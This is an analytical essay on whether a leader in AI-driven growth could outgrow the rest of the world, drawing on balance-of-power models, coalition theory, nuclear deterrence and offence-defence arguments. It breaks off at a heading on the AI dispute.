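No country currently makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on a long chain of suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading overnight, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson argues that this would delay a leader rather than stop it. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. When output doubles every year or faster, the country would soon recover from a temporary loss of this size. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms.

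His example assumes equal losses. But a country that leads in AI and depends on foreign machinery could lose more than its suppliers do and fall below half, so we can't tell from total output alone whether a country's lead is decisive.

If 51 of 100 equal economies form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Any member that expects to be left out later has a reason not to join the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that AI might let its members credibly promise not to split. A single leading country would need neither, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

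Davidson even considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on advanced AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which is about $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach $512 trillion after nine doublings. If its machines could copy themselves once a month, that would take nine months, perhaps less time than rivals would need to catch up in AI. But he estimates that soon after AGI the doubling time would be about a year, so nine doublings would take nine years. He later added that the company might grow quickly enough if AI had already improved its own software far beyond the level of AGI. He considers the scenario plausible but unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

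### Copying and theft

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. A follower may only have to buy a product and take it apart to learn what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. India's much slower catch-up shows that copying is not automatic, but the countries most likely to challenge an AI leader already have engineers, factories and capital.

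Theft can be even faster. Spies inside the American atomic programme passed on the design of the 1945 plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied closely for its first atomic bomb, tested in 1949. That programme was one of the most secret in history. A company that sells AI to the public is much less able to prevent copying, since competitors can train their own models on its models' answers. Announcements can also help competitors. According to Forethought, OpenAI made systems like its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that o1 did better with more computing power at the time of answering.

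Even without spies, the technology may spread because the leader profits from selling it. Suppose American companies have the best AI but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. A German manufacturer could then pay an American company for AI that designs robots and directs the staff who build them. If several American companies compete for its business, the manufacturer may keep most of the gain. The robots would be in Germany, and any robots they built would probably be there too. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would make American companies poorer and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

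Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the version he thinks most likely, an American-led bloc extends its existing restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another, a small group takes over the government and uses obedient AIs to run it. The outcome therefore depends on politics as much as on growth, and the openness that makes an economy productive can also prevent it from getting too far ahead.

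A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks this underestimates how secret AI research could become. Once AIs replace the human researchers, no person would have important knowledge to leak, and rivals could not place a human spy among the researchers. A leader with much better AI might also be very hard to hack. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or maybe months, unless others attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

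The argument works well for leaks from staff but is weaker for the other channels. A trained AI model is a file, so a rival can get the model by stealing the file. Secrecy also doesn't stop customers from examining the model's outputs. A leader that sold nothing would avoid this, but it would then have to build its industrial lead largely from its own resources, and the commenter's exception for attacks and embargoes covers much of what rivals would probably try.

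### Bottlenecks and limits

Accelerating growth may also be limited by steps that AI cannot speed up. If AI makes instantaneous the steps that take 90 per cent of the time in research and production, but the rest take as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. If half the time goes on building factories, waiting for materials or running experiments, the process can become at most twice as fast. Better AI may shorten those steps too, and automated construction would help. Until that happens, a leader that reaches the bottleneck first stops pulling away, and the followers can close the gap.

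A ceiling on growth has the same effect. Suppose the two economies in the accelerating example can't grow beyond 100. When the leader reaches that size, it is about ten times as large as the follower. With the same starting growth of 3 per cent a year, the follower gets there about three years later and the lead disappears, unless the leader has used those years to do something irreversible. Davidson suggests claiming resources in space, which would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one in resources.

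A ceiling does not necessarily help the follower, because a ten-to-one lead is a very large advantage while it lasts. Whether the balance survives depends on what the leader is able and willing to do in three years.

### How much is a lead of a few months worth?

Leads in AI are often measured in time, as the number of months between one developer's system and a rival's equivalent. The economic value of such a lead depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the follower grows along the same path with a fixed delay, the leader's advantage in output is:

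| Delay | Output doubles every 30 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 6% | 2 times as large |
| 4 months | 0.8% | 26% | 16 times as large |
| 1 year | 2.3% | 2 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

A four-month lead would be almost worthless in an economy that grows at today's pace, but it could be decisive in one that doubles every month. People who agree on how far ahead a country is can therefore disagree about whether its lead is dangerous if they expect different rates of growth.

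OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up about four months later, in January 2025, when it released a comparable model, R1. Forethought's essay describes R1 as copying and improving on training techniques that American companies had developed. This is good evidence that a published advance can spread quickly, even between rival countries. But it doesn't measure the gap in 2026, and it offers little evidence of how fast a secret advance would spread.

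Test results are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead. They usually compare released models, while the most important lead may be in a system that a company uses only internally. Two models can get similar scores because the test is too easy to separate them. A follower may also do well by training on the leader's answers, which keeps it within a few months of the leader but does not help it overtake. It would lose that help if the leader stopped selling access. A gap between two American companies is also not a gap between countries unless the government can direct the leading company.

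If two countries have equally good models, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies is stronger. It can do more research with the same software, so its lead may grow even while the two countries' models score the same on tests. Restrictions on chip sales are meant to keep the follower short of computing power, but they also give it a stronger reason to develop its own suppliers.

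### From an AI lead to a military one

A country can have the best AI and still be unable to defeat anyone, because it first has to design, test and build weapons from the AI's ideas and train people or machines to use them. Suppose a new weapon takes the leader 12 months to develop, and a defence takes the follower 8 months. If the follower starts 6 months after the leader, its defence is ready in month 14, so the leader has two months to use the weapon before then. If the weapon takes 15 months instead, the defence is ready first. A lead in AI can both shorten the leader's development time and delay the follower's start.

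Economic size is not enough either. By Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, China had about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5 per cent. Yet Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, with steam-powered warships and better guns. This is evidence against treating more than half of world output as a victory in itself. It is also evidence that a technological lead can be decisive without economic dominance, although Britain won trading rights and Hong Kong, not control of China.

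Nuclear weapons widen the gap between economic dominance and a decisive advantage, since a country with a small economy may still be able to destroy the leader's cities. Davidson's essay is about whether a country could dominate the world's economy, which would not by itself give it a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. He deliberately leaves out military action, including the possibility that others would attack a country before it got too far ahead.

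The United States after 1945 came closer to such an advantage than any other power in modern times. It produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and, for four years, had the only atomic bombs. But in 1947 it had only about a dozen, and the Soviet army was still the largest in Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than many American officials had expected.

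## When weaker powers combine against the strongest

The Soviet Union responded to the American lead in atomic weapons by building its own bomb. Scholars call it internal balancing when a threatened state adds to its own strength, and external balancing when it finds allies. The coalitions against Napoleon are an example of external balancing. He beat several of them one after another, but in 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain all fought him at once, and by the following spring the allied armies were in Paris.

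The oldest reason for thinking that a balance can last is external balancing, in which weaker states ally against the strongest. The closer one power comes to overcoming the rest, the more reason the rest have to combine. In the gambling example, giving the poorer gambler better odds made the game last far longer but did not stop it from ending, and allies have a similar effect. In some formal models, no state is eliminated, because any attack that could eliminate one needs a partner, and the partner refuses because it would be the next target.

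### Two powers or many?

External balancing needs at least three powers, so the number of powers ought to matter. In 1964, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that more powers make for more stability, while Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* that two is the safest number.

Deutsch and Singer started from the number of relationships between powers. Two powers have one relationship and five have ten, so each of the five has more possible partners and is more likely to need a current opponent as a partner later. Each power also has to divide its attention. One of six equal powers can give each of the others a fifth of its attention on average, perhaps too little for a quarrel to grow into a war. Arms races also slow down, because a state has to match only the part of a rival's build-up that is aimed at it.

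Waltz thought uncertainty was the greater danger. With two powers, each knows where the threat comes from, and neither can rely on anyone else to deal with it. Allies also matter less. China sided with the Soviet Union after 1949 and had broken with it by the early 1960s, but neither change upset the balance between the superpowers.

They disagree partly because they define stability differently. Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if no power came to dominate it, most of its members survived and no large war broke out. In 1964 Waltz judged stability by how peacefully a system adjusted to change and how long it lasted. By 1979 he had narrowed his definition, calling a system stable if it stayed without a ruler and the number of great powers did not change in any important way.

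Deutsch and Singer, the leading advocates of multipolarity, agreed with its critics that balances of power eventually end. In their model, even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than tightly bipolar ones. They hoped that a move towards more powers would give the world time to find a better basis for order.

It is unclear from the historical record what number of great powers is safest. Few systems have had fewer than three, and scholars do not always agree on how to count them. According to the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), three analyses put the world of 1919 in three different categories, one of them unipolar. The peace of the Cold War may also owe more to nuclear weapons than to there being only two great powers. John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that a multipolar Europe would return to wars among its major states, and so far it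 has not.

### Three states with 300 units

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook worked out a precise theory of balancing. They assumed that leaders want more resources but put the survival of their states first. They and Rose extended the theory in a book, *The Balance of Power* (1989).

Suppose that states A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 of 300 units, and that any state or alliance with more than half can take everything from the rest. No state has more than 150, but every pair does, so any two can destroy the third.

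If A and B threaten C, C can save itself by giving 30 units to A. A, B and C then hold 150, 100 and 50 units. A has exactly half, so it cannot defeat B and C together, and they cannot defeat A. A could still destroy either of them with the other's help, but neither will help, because once A gained a single unit it would hold more than half and could take everything from its partner as well.

A accepts the 30 units because it could not safely get more by fighting. B would refuse any division of C that left A with more than 150, for the same reason. So A can reach 150 units without a war.

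The other two states can save themselves in the same way. The cheapest method is always to raise the larger of the two attackers to half:

| State under threat | Cheapest transfer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 to A | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 30 to A | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| A | 50 to B | 70 | 150 | 80 |

Ordeshook and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has "system stability" if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has "resource stability" if holdings can change only because some economies do better than others. The original division of 120, 100 and 80 has system stability but not resource stability, since threats can move units from one state to another. Once one state holds exactly half the units, the system has both.

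In this theory, a state is safe only if other states need it to form a winning alliance. If the holdings are 120, 100, 70 and 10, any two of the larger states already have more than 150, half the total, and none of them reaches 150 by adding the smallest. The state with 10 units therefore has nothing to offer and can disappear. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, found that even states that no winning alliance needs keep all their resources if some coalition is always available to deter any threat. That is a large assumption, because other states would have to defend one that cannot help them in return.

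Geography also limits who can help. *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) allows for states that find it easier to attack some neighbours than others. Only certain countries can then act as balancer, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

The greatest weakness of this arrangement is that A holds exactly half of the total. If A's 150 units grow by 2 per cent in a year and everyone else's by 1 per cent, A has 153 and the others have 151.5 between them, so A can take everything. The concession that saved C has left A one year of faster growth away from hegemony, and the other two have to foresee this and act first. *The Balance of Power* includes uneven growth and preventive war for this reason.

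Concessions between just two states carry a similar risk. James Fearon's *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) considers territory that makes its owner stronger. As in a series of wars, the outcome depends on how decisive a small gain is. The stronger state may be able to demand one piece of territory after another until the weaker has little or nothing left, or the concessions may end in a stable division.

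### Dividing the victim

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) reaches a related result without letting states buy their safety. In its model, absorbing a victim's resources and turning against a different opponent both take time. If A and B both attack C, C can concentrate its resistance on B. A then takes resources from C unopposed and approaches half of all resources, so B has to change sides to stop it. C loses part of what it had but survives, because its attackers cannot trust each other with the spoils. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

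He also questions the transfer that saves C in the other theory, because it works only if B has no chance to respond. If B hears of the offer in time, it can offer C an alliance against A, which both would prefer to giving A half of everything.

In Wagner's model, systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and in one well-defined sense three-state systems are the most stable. Some distributions of power bring peace as well as survival, and the more robust of these are unequal. His most surprising result is that states may become less safe when they can make binding agreements. If A and B could bind themselves to hold 150 units each forever, they could divide C between them without fearing each other, and the resulting settlement would leave only two of the three states in existence.

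James Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and Property*, asked which divisions of wealth survive when wealth is the power to take more. A group can rob any poorer group without losing anything, and people who neither gain nor lose stay out of it. In the divisions that survive, everyone has either nothing or a share such as all, a half, a quarter or an eighth. With three states and 300 units, either one state has all 300, two have 150 each, or one has 150 and the other two have 75 each.

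An equal division among three states fails this test. If each has 100, two of them can take the third's share and stop at 150 each, where neither can beat the other. A division of 150, 75 and 75 survives because the two small states are evenly matched and neither will help the large one get more than half of the total.

The division of 150, 100 and 50, which was safe before, also fails, because the state with 100 can rob the one with 50 while the largest looks on. The two theories differ because Niou and Ordeshook require an attacker to have more than half of everything, whereas Jordan requires it only to be richer than its victim. Real wars fall somewhere between, and a balance is much safer if bystanders defend the victim. Germany did not need half of Europe's strength to conquer Poland in 1939, but it had to consider whether Britain and France would fight.

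### Fear of the next round

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) applies similar reasoning to juntas and other groups in which no institution protects the losers. In its model, members who together hold more than half of the group's total power can eliminate the rest, and the survivors may then do the same to each other. Each member's power is fixed, and a survivor's share of the prize equals its share of the survivors' total power.

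If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them together have more than half of the total of 12. But once two have won, the stronger has more than half of the remaining power and eliminates the weaker. The player with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the player with 4 refuses to join the player with 5. No attack takes place, and all three survive.

Now add a player with a power of 8. The total is 20, so a winning group needs more than 10.

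| Winning group | Total power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and any one other | 11 to 13 | 8 eliminates its partner |
| 3, 4 and 8 | 15 | 8 eliminates both partners |
| 3, 5 and 8 | 16 | The group lasts |
| 4, 5 and 8 | 17 | The group lasts |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | The group lasts |

Three of these groups would last, but the players with 3, 4 and 5 all do best in the one that excludes the player with 8. The player with 5, for instance, gets 42 per cent of the prize in a group with 3 and 4, but only 31 per cent in a group with 3 and 8. So the three combine and eliminate the player with 8. The strongest player is in danger here unless it has more than half of the total.

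When powers are nearly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on last. A group of four cannot last because three members can eliminate the fourth and then stop. A group of seven can last because it would take at least four members to win, and no group of four, five or six would hold together afterwards. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of this work, concluded that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. If the result about group sizes applies to states, the number of powers can fall without falling to one.

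Fear of the next round protects the players. The player with 3 would gain from eliminating the player with 5 if the game ended there, and it refrains only because it expects to be the next victim. This restraint requires foresight, a good estimate of everybody's strength, and powers that stay roughly as they are. If the player with 5 grew to 8 while the others stayed at 3 and 4, it would have more than half of the total and would not need a partner.

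*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that the two weaker powers in a three-power system usually ally against the strongest, but that both rush to seize what they can when the third suddenly declines. One of its three cases, sixth-century China, shows how a state that takes the immediate gain can end up worse off. In 573 the southern state of Chen attacked the weakening Northern Qi and took land from it. Northern Zhou conquered the rest of Northern Qi in 577 and took Chen's new land soon afterwards. The Sui dynasty, which replaced Northern Zhou, conquered Chen in 589.

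### How balancing fails

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed the temptation to leave the effort to others as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any one state can stop the leader but would lose 10 by doing so, and that every state loses 40 if nobody acts. If the states decide separately and each is equally likely to act, each will act just often enough that the others do equally well on average by acting or waiting. The chance that nobody acts is then (10/40)^(N/(N − 1)), where N is the number of states. It rises from 6 per cent with two states to 18 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten.

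This counts against Deutsch and Singer, since a failure to defend becomes more likely as the number of potential defenders grows. Real states do better than this because they can negotiate and see who has already committed troops, though they can also do worse because it usually takes several of them to stop a strong leading power. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped to leave much of the burden of containing Germany to the others. Germany defeated France in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

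States may also misjudge who is dangerous. In 1866 Napoleon III stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria, partly because he expected it to be long and to exhaust both sides. Prussia won in seven weeks. Four years later France fought alone against Prussia and its German allies and lost.

Some states join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. Bavaria allied with Napoleon in 1805 and gained land, and its ruler became a king. A few such decisions can leave the remaining states too weak to match the leader. If a leader has 45 per cent of all power and five other states have 11 per cent each, the five can outmatch it only if they all take part. If one changes sides, the leader has 56 per cent. Each of the five knows this, so a state that suspects another will desert has a reason to desert first.

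Finally, a coalition takes time to form. Suppose a leader has 40 units, its rivals have 60 between them, and only the leader grows. At 3 per cent a year, the leader matches its rivals' combined total in about 14 years. If it doubles every year, it does so in seven months, and governments often need longer than that to agree on a treaty. Balancing may therefore have worked better in the past than it would in a period of very rapid growth.

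### Power gathered in small steps

Allies may also miss their chance because they cannot see how strong the leader has become. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models this problem inside dictatorships. In the model, a dictator shares power with allies who can threaten him with a coup. He can secretly take more power at their expense, for example by promoting loyal officers, and they see only imperfect signs of it. A coup may fail, so they hesitate to start one over a small suspicion.

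Suppose the allies receive benefits worth 60. A coup would be worth 100 to them if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and it has a 55 per cent chance of success. It is worth 55 on average, so they stay loyal as long as the dictator does not cut their benefits below that. But if each unnoticed step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, a coup is worth only 15 after eight steps. The dictator can then cut their benefits from 60 to 15 without causing them to rebel.

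Svolik calls a ruler whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him an established autocrat. Before that point, the allies risk overthrowing a dictator who has kept his side of the bargain or tolerating one who has not. The longer a dictator survives, the more likely it is that his allies can no longer remove him.

Svolik also counted how dictators fell. Between 1945 and 2002, 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means:

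| How they fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders, usually in a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Most of the threat therefore came from people close to the dictator. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) cites earlier work by Svolik for the view that a leader's vulnerability to his inner circle may be what mainly determines how long an autocratic regime lasts. The table shows who brought down the dictators who fell, but it leaves out leaders who died in office, including those who had grown too strong to remove. It doesn't measure how often allies managed to restrain a dictator.

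The equivalent among states is a build-up too gradual or too secret for any single step to justify a war. But states are better protected than a dictator's allies because each has its own army and territory, so a rival has to overcome them by force and can't just replace a few officers.

### A test on the Second World War

A newer family of models describes how states divide their strength when they have several enemies and friends. In *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li and Morse, 2018), each country can use its power to attack enemies or support itself and its friends. A country is safe if its own efforts plus its friends' support exceed the attacks on it, and "precarious" if the two are equal.

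In one of their examples, three countries with powers of 8, 6 and 4 are all enemies. All three can survive in a precarious balance if each pair directs equal force at each other, leaving no country with any to spare: 5 units each way between the two strongest, 3 between the strongest and the weakest, and 1 between the two weakest. In other equilibria only one country survives, and it can be any of the three. Even the weakest can outlast the other two if they exhaust themselves against each other. Catherine the Great tried something like this in 1791, when she told her secretary that she wanted Austria and Prussia busy with France so that she would have her hands free.

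In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, Zhang, Li and Mei (2025) modelled more ruthless countries. Each puts its own survival first, and will then sacrifice one friend to save others or weaken more enemies. They proved that three or more countries that are all hostile to each other cannot all be safe. If one country is stronger than all the rest combined, only that country is safe. Otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody is safe. A balance among countries without friends can therefore last in this model, but it leaves them no margin for error.

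To test the model, Zhang and his co-authors used historical records of alliances and military disputes to decide which countries were friends and which were enemies in each year from 1939 to 1945. They measured power with a standard index of national capabilities. For each year they ran the game 10,000 times from random starting points and calculated how often each country avoided danger. If a country avoided danger in more than half of the outcomes, they predicted no war on its territory the following year. The predictions were right more than 74 per cent of the time in every year, and 76.8 per cent on average.

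Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 60 to 75 per cent that earlier quantitative studies typically achieved. A harder test would compare it with guessing the most common outcome for every country. Their second test has the same problem. The model predicted with about 81 per cent accuracy whether countries' economies would grow in the years from 1955 to 2002, but most economies grow in most years, so someone who always predicted growth would also have done well.

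The test also gives little evidence about whether weaker powers will combine against a leader, because the model starts with friends and enemies already specified. In 1939 it was hard to predict who would be on which side. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany that August, and less than two years later it was fighting alongside Britain.

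## How deterrence and defence hold a balance in place

Allies may arrive late or change sides, so a state's survival often depends on what it can do alone. It can make itself hard to conquer, which is defence, or threaten an attacker with more harm than the conquest is worth, which is deterrence.

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take something by force compared with holding it. Writers also use the term for other things, such as how much damage an attack does or how easily one side can coerce the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. The survival of independent powers depends on whether attackers can conquer them.

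### When one side's safety threatens another's

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when states that want only to keep what they have can live safely side by side. They face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

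How bad the dilemma is depends partly on the cost of answering a rival's build-up. Suppose that £1 spent on attack can be offset with 50p of defence, and that each side treats the other's new forces as a threat. If one side spends an extra £100 million, the other responds with £50 million, the first with £25 million and so on, and the race tapers off at a total of £200 million. If it takes £1.50 to offset each £1, spending grows from £100 million to £150 million to £225 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or attacks.

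It also matters whether a state can defend itself with weapons that are no use for attack. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive forces look like offensive ones** | Arms races, and strong reasons to strike first | States threaten each other somewhat, but can all be fairly safe |
| **Defensive forces look different** | Conquest is possible, but aggressors reveal themselves by what they build | Very stable |

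He thought most of history had been closest to the world at the top right, because attackers usually have to cross open ground or get past fortifications, and because armies used for defence can also attack. If defence is strong enough and states are of similar size, conquest becomes nearly impossible. A balance can then last even if states have no allies and don't trust each other.

But leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they have misjudged it badly. Bismarck's quick, easy victories convinced Europe that the side that attacked first would win the next war. In 1914 this belief made governments hurry to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns then produced four years of near-deadlock. France and Britain learned from that war to trust in defence, which failed France in 1940.

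### Why conquest stops paying

Jervis argued that if both sides can retaliate after absorbing a first strike (a second-strike capability), the result is equivalent to a world in which defence has the advantage, even though nuclear weapons make cities almost impossible to defend. Both sides can have this capability at once, and it is fairly cheap. When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and much of that went on insurance against very unlikely failures.

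More destructive weapons can preserve a balance by lowering the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker is sure to win but would lose the prize and suffer damage D if retaliation followed. If conquest is worth V, attacking leaves the attacker better off on average only if the chance of retaliation is below V/(V + D), which falls as D rises.

| Value of conquest | Cost of retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
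|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

In the first row, the victim has to be quite likely to hit back to deter an attack. In the third, even a small chance that one submarine survives and its commander fires is enough. This also helps with the old puzzle of why a country that has already lost everything would bother to retaliate, because the attacker can be deterred without being sure that it would.

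High stakes can encourage rivals to attack while strong weapons deter them, but the claim that balances must end includes the premise that both push rivals towards an outcome. In the bottom row of the table, the weapons are as destructive as in the third row but the prize is much larger, so retaliation has to be far more likely to deter an attack. If leaders come to see control of AI as control of the whole future, an arsenal that deters them today might no longer do so.

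A weapon pushes rivals towards victory when it can destroy the other side's means of retaliation. The hydrogen bomb could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but the extra power did not help either side find the submarines that could retaliate. It made war much worse without making conquest easier. The premise is therefore too broad as stated. The Cold War is a strong case against it, but it is only one case, and a short one for a claim about the long run.

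Jervis noted that deterrence reverses the usual meaning of defensive weapons. A missile that can hit only cities is defensive, because its owner would use it only in retaliation. Shelters, city defences and the ability to hunt missile submarines are offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. He also acknowledged that states have interests beyond their borders. An arsenal that reliably protects the United States may not convince an enemy that it would risk its own cities to defend Berlin.

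### The fear of being second

Even if neither side wants war, each might attack because it fears that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could talk themselves into war in this way. The analysis later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) used a game with these payoffs, A's first:

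| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides. If A expects B to wait, A gets 1 by waiting and 0.5 by attacking, so it waits. If A expects B to attack, A gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by waiting, so it attacks. Joint peace and joint war are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

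Suppose there is a chance P that B attacks through madness, error or accident. If P is 20 per cent, A gets 0.7 on average by waiting (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.4 by attacking. If P is 60 per cent, A gets 0.1 by waiting and 0.2 by attacking. In general, if h is the gain from a successful surprise attack and −h the loss from suffering one, waiting is better only if P is below 1 − h.

| Gain from striking first (h) | Highest chance of an irrational attack that peace can survive |
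|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 1.2 | None |

Once h is above 1, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The peaceful equilibrium disappears, and both sides end up with 0 instead of the 1 they could have had. A new sensor or a more accurate missile can cause this by raising h above 1, even if neither side has become more aggressive.

In this game, fears of attack do not multiply when A worries that B worries about A, although Schelling expected them to. Unless the basic chance of an irrational attack is high enough to make someone strike, the extra layers of suspicion change nothing. Fears do multiply if people shoot because they are nervous, since each side then becomes more nervous, and more likely to shoot, as the other does. Which version fits a real crisis depends on how well leaders and officers stay calm.

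The game implies that a state should sometimes pay to improve its enemy's warning system, so that its own surprise attack is less likely to succeed. If a surprise attack worth 1.2 succeeds only half the time and otherwise leads to the same joint war as before, worth 0, its average value falls to 0.6 and peace becomes possible again. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

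He also argued that the danger of surprise attack can be a reason to allow each side more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose each missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one on the other side, and a country needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate properly. If each side has 20, an attack leaves ten on average. If the attacker has secretly built 20 more, it can fire two at each target and leave only five. If each side has 200, an attacker with 20 extra missiles still leaves 95. Larger arsenals can therefore make deterrence less vulnerable to cheating, though they also make a war more destructive. Putting several warheads on one missile makes deterrence more vulnerable, because a single missile can then destroy several of the enemy's.

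### Deterrence by risk

Threats of certain destruction are hard to believe if carrying them out would be suicide. Schelling thought that states often make a more credible threat, which is to create a situation that neither side fully controls. If two people are in a small boat and one threatens to drown them both, he may not be believed, but he will be if he starts rocking the boat. Limited wars, alerts and blockades work partly by creating this kind of shared risk.

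The possibility of ruin is part of what keeps rivals from attacking, so removing every chance of an accident would also weaken some of their threats. Deterrence can therefore make victory less likely while maintaining the yearly risk of ruin, which weakens the argument that it can hold a balance for ever.

### More nuclear powers

Extra nuclear powers make victory harder because a would-be hegemon has to disarm all of them. Each of today's nine nuclear states would face eight rivals. If it had a 95 per cent chance of fully disarming any one of them, and the results were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of disarming all eight. An attack on one rival also uses up weapons and alarms the rest. The results would not be independent if a single breakthrough exposed every submarine, so extra powers give less protection against a general advance in technology than against ordinary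 military planning.

With more nuclear states, more can also go wrong, since nine states make 36 pairs that could go to war. A state that detects a missile launched from the sea may not know whose it is. If three states each insist on matching the other two combined, they cannot all succeed. If A has as much as B and C together, B can match A and C together only if C has nothing. Their arms race has no stable end point unless they settle for enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate.

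### Finding and destroying a hidden arsenal

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was eroding the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. Better accuracy makes hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensing makes mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

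A warhead's accuracy affects its chance of destroying a missile silo more than its explosive power does. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius within which half of all warheads land. If one warhead is fired at each of 100 silos and must land within 200 metres to destroy its target, about 50 silos survive when that radius is 200 metres, but only about six survive when it is 100 metres. Getting the same improvement without better accuracy would take about eight times the explosive power.

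Submarines are harder to destroy. If a country has five at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives. A single submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

Missile defence threatens deterrence much more when an attacker combines it with a first strike. A system that stops 90 per cent of warheads lets through about ten from a full salvo of 100. If a first strike has left the victim with only five warheads, the same system has a 59 per cent chance of stopping them all.

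### What happens as both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that growing investment on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker while both sides are spending little and the defender once they are spending a lot.

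As attackers and defenders become equally better at finding software flaws, the attacker's chance of success first rises and then falls. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search for them with equal skill, the defender to repair them and the attacker to exploit them. If each side has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that the defender has missed. At 50 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to find one. At 99.9 per cent, the attacker's chance falls back to about 10 per cent, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. This result depends on the defender keeping up, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that many organisations will not.

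*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missiles were likely to favour attack as investment grows. If defences always stop 90 per cent of missiles, an attack with ten gets one through and an attack with 1,000 gets 100 through. This is reassuring for nuclear deterrence, because the missiles that get through may be the victim's retaliation. If AI made both sides ten times richer, each side's arsenal could still deter the other, even if both spent heavily on interceptors.

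### The dispute over AI

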